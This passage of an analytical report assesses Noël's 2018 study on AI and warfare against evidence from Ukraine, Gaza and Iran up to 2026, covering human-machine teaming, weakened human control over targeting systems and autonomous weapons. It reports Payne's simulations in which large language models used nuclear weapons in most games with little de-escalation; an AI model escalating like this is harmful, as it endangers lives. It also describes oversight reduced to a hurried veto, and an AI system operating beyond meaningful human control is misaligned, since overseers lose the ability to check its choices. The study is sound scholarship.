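Noël's other model is the "centaur", a chess player who may consult computers, books and other people during a game but chooses the moves. In 2005, two amateurs with three personal computers beat grandmasters and supercomputers to win a freestyle tournament with a $20,000 prize. According to Noël, they succeeded by studying each opponent's personality and style, then choosing whichever of their computers' suggested moves would trouble that opponent most, rather than looking for the best possible move.

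This result is a success for human judgment, but chess players can see the whole board and know all the rules. It was also thirteen years old when Noël wrote. In his last chapter he describes a newer program, AlphaZero, sacrificing a bishop for reasons that strong players understood only afterwards. People who don't understand why a move is good will find it harder to choose well among a machine's suggestions.

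On the battlefield, the centaur becomes the shepherd of a flock of specialised robots. Noël takes this model, called flocking, from *Loyal Wingman, Flocking, and Swarming* (2018), by Wassmuth and Blair. The shepherd can keep the robots close or spread them over a wide area. He can make them follow set procedures before firing, or authorise them in advance to destroy anything they identify as hostile. Advance authorisation puts him "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". He can interrupt the machines but need not approve each action, which leaves him free to handle surprises. Noël warns that flocking will have to wait until the robots are more reliable and leaders understand their algorithms.

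Noël cites Hawley's paper on the Patriot but leaves out a serious objection it contains. Hawley finds that people are very poor at this kind of supervision. They cannot stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, and they are slow to understand the situation again when something does. He calls the space between manual control and fully reliable automation a "dangerous middle ground", and Noël wants to put the shepherd close to it. Hawley still accepts high automation where people could not keep up, as in an attack by many ballistic missiles at once. But he wants crews to treat the system as fallible and to build real expertise, which takes far more training than the Patriot crews received.

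Noël also concedes that the shepherd's control may be an illusion, because he can act only on the information the AI selects for him. But he argues that the partnership would still be balanced and satisfactory, since it would use the strengths of both sides.

This does not answer the objection. A division of labour can be efficient even if one partner controls everything the other sees. Noël could have pointed out that commanders have always relied on staff to filter their information, but commanders can question their staff, and he has just explained why a neural network is hard to question. A better remedy would be to give the shepherd sources that the AI does not control. The Tornado inquiry supports this, because it judged that a wider view of the air traffic would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

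In the November editorial, Noël expects effectiveness in combat to decide whether the loyal wingman, flocking or full automation prevails. This weakens the compromise further because, if he is right, flocking will last only as long as the human shepherd helps the robots win.

### Robots in the ranks and the Party in command

Machines could also look after soldiers' mental health. Noël mentions Ellie, a virtual therapist that helps treat veterans with post-traumatic stress. It talks gently with patients and looks for gestures that suggest distress. Robots posted to units could chat with soldiers, detect depression that they would hide from their comrades, and calm or encourage them in battle.

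Noël recalls a platoon of the 101st Airborne in Iraq in 2005, worn down by losses and short of leaders. Some of its soldiers raped a 14-year-old girl and killed her and her family. He admits it would be very simplistic to say a robot could have stopped them, but thinks they might have found it easier to confide in one. Soldiers might just as well see the robot as an informer, so he wants officers and soldiers to agree beforehand on the few things it may report. He also cites a 2011 survey of 746 men and women on operations, 80% of whom liked or appreciated working with robots, though liking a machine that takes risks for them doesn't mean they would confide in it.

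Political culture may affect how much armies delegate to machines. The Chinese army centralises decisions and discourages initiative in the lower ranks, and its senior officers have used modern communications to manage their subordinates more closely. Noël therefore thinks it might confine AI to certain tasks at the tactical level and reserve its use at higher levels for officers loyal to the Party. Robots would also reduce the number of soldiers whose loyalty the Party has to secure.

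Noël then qualifies this picture. The Chinese army will need young graduates, who may cite an AI's "scientific" advice against their superiors, and some Chinese generals already favour the centaur model. Armies also copy what works, as the rest of Europe copied Napoleon's army corps. Robert Work of the Pentagon hoped that copying American methods would change an authoritarian rival's society and make war less likely. Noël builds on this hope, suggesting that AI could act as a virus inside the Party's organisation. His own evidence counts against this, since the last wave of information technology strengthened control from the top.

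### Strong AI and the disappearance of the warrior

The last chapter concerns strong AI, which would match people at everything they do. Noël expects it to forecast events further ahead, somewhat as meteorologists forecast the weather, and expects these forecasts to tempt governments into preventive wars. American planners had tried to predict the knock-on effects of their strikes until General James Mattis attacked the method in 2008, arguing that war is too chaotic for it. Noël thinks a strong AI might predict these effects better, though it would not eliminate the chaos of war.

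Noël's main argument starts from Clausewitz, who described war as the interaction of three elements. The people bring passion. The commander and the army bring courage, talent and the free activity of the mind amid probability and chance. Politics brings reason, or "pure understanding". He argues that strong AI would shrink the commander's part. It would identify the best course of action, as a satellite navigation system finds the best route, and ignoring its advice would have negative consequences. It would also leave less to chance by anticipating accidents or adapting to them, and automation would leave less room for courage.

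Political reason would then extend to the smallest details of operations, with machines as the main strategists. Leaders would use exactly as much violence as their aims required. War would lose what Clausewitz called its own grammar. Noël writes that war would still exist but warriors would have disappeared, and operators would merely check that events matched the politicians' wishes.

The argument needs several premises:

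- Engineers can build strong AI.
- It can find the best course even against an enemy with a comparable machine.
- Political leaders can give it clear and stable aims.
- It pursues those aims and no others.
- Leaders follow its advice even when they do not understand it.

Noël's premise about the enemy is doubtful. A navigation system works because nobody is trying to mislead it, but two strong AIs at war would each have reason to be unpredictable. This would bring back much of the uncertainty that Noël expects them to remove.

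Political aims are seldom clear or stable either, and public anger can change them in the middle of a war. Noël says little about the people's passions, although they are one of the three parts of Clausewitz's scheme. He also describes the machine as a "pure spirit" following rules it has made for itself, which gives little reason to expect it to serve its leaders so exactly. A few pages earlier, he suggests that a duel between AIs could reflect the programmers' expertise or the biases that military leaders had introduced. In the December article, he is more careful and says that AI would approach pure rationality without reaching it.

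In the November editorial, Noël recognises that leaders, too, could reject a machine's unexpected move in war, even if it would have brought victory. AlphaGo made such a move in its second game against Lee Sedol, one that a human had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. Lee left the table for fifteen minutes, and AlphaGo won the game.

If every premise held, generals would matter much less, but the nature of war would not necessarily have changed. Clausewitz's definition of war as violence meant to impose our will would still apply. Noël shows how one of the three elements might wither, and he is right to present his conclusion as a possibility.

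### Three degrees of change

In December 2018 Noël described three possible stages. Weak AI would at first prolong the 1990s revolution in military affairs. Widespread automation could then start a military revolution, a deeper upheaval that also changes politics and society. Strong AI would bring a "mutation" in the relation between humans and war.

This is clearer than the October study because it says a military revolution would come from armies adopting AI and automation together on a large scale. The loyal wingman might last only a generation or two before something more autonomous replaced it. There would be fewer soldiers, and people would admire them for using the right amount of force as well as for facing danger. Citizens might change most. Machiavelli thought that Italian cities lost their military spirit by hiring mercenaries, and Noël fears that people who entrusted their safety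 to algorithms would stop thinking about war until their robots failed them. An enemy beaten on the battlefield could still retaliate against civilians or the economy.

Noël ends the article by comparing observers of AI to someone in the sixteenth century trying to foresee the effects of gunpowder. Such a person might have imagined rifles, then ever larger cannon, and finally weapons powerful enough to endanger the species. Noël warns that strong AI or a superintelligence could likewise put humanity's future at risk, and that people would have to set up technical and organisational barriers to make extinction less likely, as nuclear strategists did.

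Two months earlier, in October, Noël had treated extinction mainly as a distraction. He suspected companies of exploiting talk of the singularity, the moment when machines overtake people, and compared fears of extinction to the stories of the Golem and Frankenstein. By December he treats extinction as a danger that strategists may have to manage. The two positions are compatible, since a distant risk can be real even if some people exploit it. But he does not explain how strong AI would come to threaten humanity, and the machine strategist he describes in both texts carries out its leaders' wishes.

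## Reception since 2018 and later evidence

### Press and scholarly reception

The journalist Nathalie Guibert discussed Noël's study in *Le Monde* on 16 October 2018, the day IFRI released it. In *Les défis militaires de l'intelligence artificielle* (2018), she quoted the study's description of AI as "the main path to tactical superiority" (translated). She also reported Noël's doubt that robots would always stay tied to a human leader, as the loyal wingman model requires. She repeated his account of ALPHA beating a seasoned fighter pilot, which brought his misleading description of Gene Lee to a much larger audience.

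Guibert added that a Rafale fighter produced several terabytes of data per flight hour, and that each of three new observation satellites would yield a hundred times as much information as all the satellites French forces were then using for observation. These figures fit Noël's argument that armies collect more data than people can examine. But she introduced the study as one about "this new revolution" (translated), although Noël's title is a question and his answer for weak AI is probably no.

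Scholars seem to have paid less attention to the study. No critical review of it has come to light. Bellais (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Defense*, and De Neve (2021), in *Les organisations de défense face aux défis de l'intelligence artificielle*, write on the same subject but do not list it in their bibliographies. Both knew IFRI's publications. Bellais, a defence economist, lists a 2019 paper from the same series as Noël's, and De Neve, a researcher at Belgium's Royal Higher Institute for Defence, lists an article from *Politique étrangère*. De Neve also lists Nocetti (2019), in *Intelligence artificielle et politique internationale*, which IFRI published a year after Noël's study. Nocetti does not cite Noël in his introduction or first chapter. These authors may still have read Noël, but there is no evidence that he influenced them.

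Bellais and De Neve reached similar conclusions. Bellais treats AI as an enabler that improves existing military capabilities, and De Neve concludes that new methods of war add to the old ones without replacing them. Much of the similarity probably comes from shared sources. Bellais draws on Robert Work and Elsa Kania, and De Neve on Horowitz and Ganascia, all of whom Noël had also used.

Noël later reviewed *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in the winter 2020–21 issue of *Politique étrangère*. He presented the book's main question as how people could keep control of a machine more intelligent than the most brilliant humans and prevent it from causing the worst disasters. His own 2018 texts had barely touched on this problem.

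### Attack and defence

Four of Noël's claims can be checked against the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. Much of the evidence comes from two 2026 articles in *Politique étrangère*, one by the military historian Hew Strachan and the other by Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, who heads IFRI's centre on the geopolitics of technology. Neither article cites Noël, so the comparison with his claims is this report's own.

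In October 2018 Noël had no doubt that AI would favour the attacker, but by December wrote only that it could. The front in Ukraine counts against even this weaker claim. Strachan (2026), in *War and Technology*, sees a land war in which the defence has the advantage and aircraft, drones and guided missiles have together produced a stalemate. De Roucy-Rochegonde (2026), in *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?*, describes ground changing hands metre by metre. Drones threaten anyone who appears in a "kill box" along the front, much as machine guns and artillery did in the no man's land of 1916.

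Noël expected faster observation to hurt defenders. In Ukraine it seems to have hurt any force that moves or gathers in large numbers, and an attacker has to do both. Strachan adds that a defender can still take cover or go underground.

Ukraine is an imperfect test because people fly many of the drones themselves by live video, so the stalemate is better evidence about cheap aircraft and cameras than about AI. A single reported attack points the other way. On 13 April 2026 Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukrainian forces had taken an enemy position using only robots and drones, which he called a first in history. If such attacks became routine, attackers could cross the kill box without losing soldiers.

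The best case for Noël's claim comes from Iran. De Roucy-Rochegonde reports that in the American-Israeli campaign of February and March 2026, the attackers used Maven to strike more than 900 targets in twelve hours and killed fourteen of the regime's fifteen most senior figures. This is close to the new blitzkrieg Noël had imagined. But Iran had no comparable AI to respond with, and the regime survived. Sophia Mahroug explains that power in Iran rests on decentralised decision-making, according to the summary of her article in the September issue's contents list (Politique étrangère, *Sommaire*, 2026). In theSeptember editorial's assessment, overwhelming technical superiority had brought no decisive result on the ground and had even led to a strategic rout (Politique étrangère, 2026).

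AI favoured the attacker in the opening strikes of an air campaign against a weaker enemy, but this is too narrow a case to overturn Clausewitz's maxim that defence is the stronger form of war.

### Air, sea and land

Noël expected AI to bring its first gains at sea and in the air. The campaign against Iran fits this expectation, but the war in Ukraine fits it badly, because it is fought mainly on land and AI spread early there. AI-coordinated drone swarms made by the start-up Swarmer have been in action at the front since spring 2024. According to de Roucy-Rochegonde, such companies develop in a few months what an ordinary arms programme would have taken ten years to produce.

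Bellais explains Ukraine's use of AI on land better than Noël does. He argued in 2019 that armies adopt new technology slowly in peacetime because soldiers distrust unproven equipment, organisations resist change and replacing existing equipment is expensive. He expected an emergency to speed up adoption. Ukraine needed help on land, so it used AI there, whether or not land was the easiest place to start.

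Small drones also do not fit neatly into Noël's distinction between air and land. They fly through open air, which he considered easy for algorithms, but they fight in the land battle, where some of the difficulty he expected remains. Strachan notes that operators cannot see through mist and rain to guide their drones, and that thermal cameras do not help identify people beyond about a thousand metres in the dark.

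Noël also had good reason to think that the presence of people makes land warfare harder for AI. On the first day of the Iran campaign, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed 168 people, most of them schoolgirls. Amnesty International blamed outdated intelligence, and no AI program had identified it as outdated. Analysts can look up a missile's range, which changes slowly, but they may not be able to see from above that the people inside a building have changed.

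Strachan expects new technology to hold fleets back because coastal defences will detect surface ships far from shore and make opposed landings impossible. Noël had thought that AI would counter defences of this kind more easily than any other strategy. Both views are forecasts, and the wars Strachan discusses do not show which is right.

### Who decides to fire

Noël wanted a human shepherd to stay in command of the robots but conceded that this control might be an illusion. Evidence from Gaza makes that concession look more important than the proposal. Operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting program, had only a few tens of seconds to approve each target, according to a +972 Magazine investigation cited by de Roucy-Rochegonde. In *From Ukraine to Gaza*, Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde (2024) put the time for some firing decisions at a few seconds.

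Besides having little time, the operators did not know which pieces of intelligence had led the system to choose a particular person. They knew only what kinds it used, such as drone images and intercepted calls. De Roucy-Rochegonde therefore thinks the human in the loop may keep no more than a veto. An operator can hardly use even a veto well with a few seconds to decide and no reasons to examine. John Hawley had found much the same weakness in Patriot missile crews.

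Maven's record in Iran raises the same doubt on a larger scale. More than 900 targets in twelve hours is more than one every 48 seconds, but many officers can work at once, so the rate does not show how long anyone spent on each target. De Roucy-Rochegonde treats the Minab strike as an example of people trusting the machine instead of checking the facts. She may be right, but her evidence is too thin to establish it. An outdated file can also mislead a staff that uses no AI, and she does not show what part Maven played in choosing that target.

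On 10 June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, disclosed that fully autonomous systems had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, in a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The systems fired without a human decision, which the people Noël calls military humanists would forbid.

France's defence AI agency and the army's Future Combat Command are running a project called Pendragon, which is due to give the army its first robotic combat unit by summer 2027. The unit will have about fifteen ground robots and sixty aerial drones. It resembles the flock under a human shepherd that Noël described, except that the robots will be able to carry out missions in complete autonomy. The shepherd's role during such a mission will depend on the orders he gives beforehand.

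Noël also treated the question as one between soldiers and machines, and left out the companies that supply the software. On 4 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security after a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. De Roucy-Rochegonde concludes that a private company had in effect vetoed the use of a military capability. "Veto" seems too strong, since a government can look for another supplier, though an army that builds its operations around one company's model will find it hard to switch during a war.

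### The models between weak and strong AI

Noël's division of AI into weak and strong is the part of the study that has aged worst. His weak AIs each did one job, whereas a general-purpose language model of 2026 can write software, summarise intelligence reports and play the leader of a nuclear power. Such a model is not weak AI in his sense, but it would count as strong AI only if it matched people at everything they do.

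Kenneth Payne, whose work Noël used in 2018, has since tested three leading large language models as strategists in a tournament of 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. After an enemy strike, the models tried to de-escalate only 18% of the time. Payne observes that they treated nuclear weapons as just another instrument, without regard to a moral threshold.

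These results fit poorly with Noël's expectation that a machine strategist would use exactly as much violence as politics required. But they come from a game in which nobody could die, and de Roucy-Rochegonde, who reports them, gives no figures for human players in the same crises. A model might also behave differently if a government gave it other instructions.

General-purpose models have reached weak armed groups as well as great powers. According to a July 2026 report from the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, Boko Haram now uses AI systematically, for purposes ranging from propaganda to making explosives. Noël correctly forecast that insurgents would adopt AI through ordinary commercial products. De Roucy-Rochegonde counts 469 non-state groups that used armed drones in attacks in 2025, while only ten had access to such weapons in 2010. These figures are weaker evidence of the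 spread of AI, because a drone can carry a bomb without it.

Noël framed his two main judgments in terms of weak and strong AI. The models now in use fall between the two, so neither judgment covers them directly. His December article holds up better on this point, because he argues there that a military revolution depends on how widely armies adopt AI and automation together.

### Strachan on an approaching revolution

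*Politique étrangère* published two articles on Noël's question in 2026, Strachan's on 2 June and de Roucy-Rochegonde's on 8 September, in a set of articles on the new forms of war. Louis Gautier also wrote for that set. According to the journal's contents list, he urges France to reform its defence policy to take account of AI's revolution in military affairs. He takes a new revolution for granted, whereas Noël saw AI as prolonging the one of the 1990s.

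Strachan, who taught at Oxford and St Andrews, is closer to Noël. He finds that new technology has so far changed war by evolution. Armies must combine each new system with older equipment, and the enemy adapts. He names three things that could break this pattern:

- the actual use of nuclear weapons
- software that combines fire from land, sea, air and space within minutes or seconds
- artificial general intelligence, which is roughly Noël's strong AI

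Noël would agree about the last, but he and Strachan disagree about the software. Strachan notes that the idea, the "system of systems", dates from the 1990s. Noël sees that as a reason to speak of continuity, but Strachan thinks that carrying out the idea could still be revolutionary. Forces could strike one target together without gathering in one place, and junior commanders could react without waiting for orders from above. Strachan's position is more persuasive here, because a thirty-year-old idea can still transform armies once somebody makes it work.

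Strachan is less careful about AI itself. He writes that it is currently no better than the human material it takes from the internet, but AlphaGo Zero, one of Noël's examples, had surpassed the best players by playing against itself. A page later he says that elements of general intelligence are already in operation, so it is unclear how far away he thinks his third condition is.

Noël and Strachan both expect keeping a human in command to become a disadvantage. Strachan warns that it could produce slower and worse decisions, and asks how a general would feel about overruling the machine's analysis. Both also expect politicians to become more involved in military operations. Noël thought strong AI would bring this about, while Strachan shows that a video link is enough. Barack Obama watched the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, and Donald Trump watched the capture of Nicolás Maduro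 on 3 January 2026. Strachan doubts that politicians always know enough about war to use this power well.

Noël and Strachan disagree most about violence. Noël expected measured force, but Strachan thinks precision encourages armies to fire more, perhaps because better intelligence gives them more legitimate targets. His evidence, which he calls circumstantial, includes the Israeli army's figure of 70,000 direct deaths in Gaza, most of them civilians. The British army wants to double its lethality without adding soldiers, and a recent American exercise aimed to take out 1,500 targets a day.

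### De Roucy-Rochegonde on the nature of war

De Roucy-Rochegonde goes further than either. She begins with the case for continuity, including the resemblance between the war in Ukraine and the First World War, and grants that it rests on a rigorous reading of military history. But she thinks this case wrongly treats technology as a neutral tool. Drawing on Clausewitz's view that war is an act of human will, she argues that AI changes war by changing the humans who wage it.

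She describes three changes. Judgment weakens because officers must approve recommendations quickly and cannot see the reasons for them. Responsibility becomes hard to assign. After Minab, one could blame the operator, the engineer who trained the model or whoever supplied the old data, and nobody can put an algorithm on trial. Finally, soldiers stop sharing the danger. Following Albert Camus, she holds that the right to kill in war depends on being ready to die, and an operator who sends robots against people does not risk death.

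Noël's study also covers much of this, including the warrior's identity, who is answerable for a shot and the commander's shrinking role, and he and de Roucy-Rochegonde rely on the same passage of Clausewitz. Noël thought the change would require machines so good that ignoring them would be foolish. De Roucy-Rochegonde thinks today's fallible systems are enough to cause it, because people defer to them anyway. She fears that commanders will keep making decisions but make them badly, whereas Noël feared they would have nothing left to decide.

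Her account of present practice is stronger than her conclusion. To show that people lose abilities they hand over to machines, she cites studies in which regular users of satellite navigation made less use of the part of the brain that handles spatial memory. Spatial memory is very different from an officer's judgment in combat. An officer who approves targets too quickly is still waging war by Clausewitz's definition. She herself reports the argument, made by those who see continuity in war, that AI has never made the political choice to go to war.

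De Roucy-Rochegonde is more convincing about a future war between two powers with equally good AI. Each system would treat the other's adjustments as threats and respond within seconds. In 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev had days to write to each other, hesitate and back down. Leaders in a war at machine speed might have minutes, and a side that stopped to consult a human would be at a disadvantage. Noël also imagined a duel between two AIs, but he expected strong AI to bring war more firmly under political control, whereas political leaders would be the first to lose control if de Roucy-Rochegonde is right about the speed.
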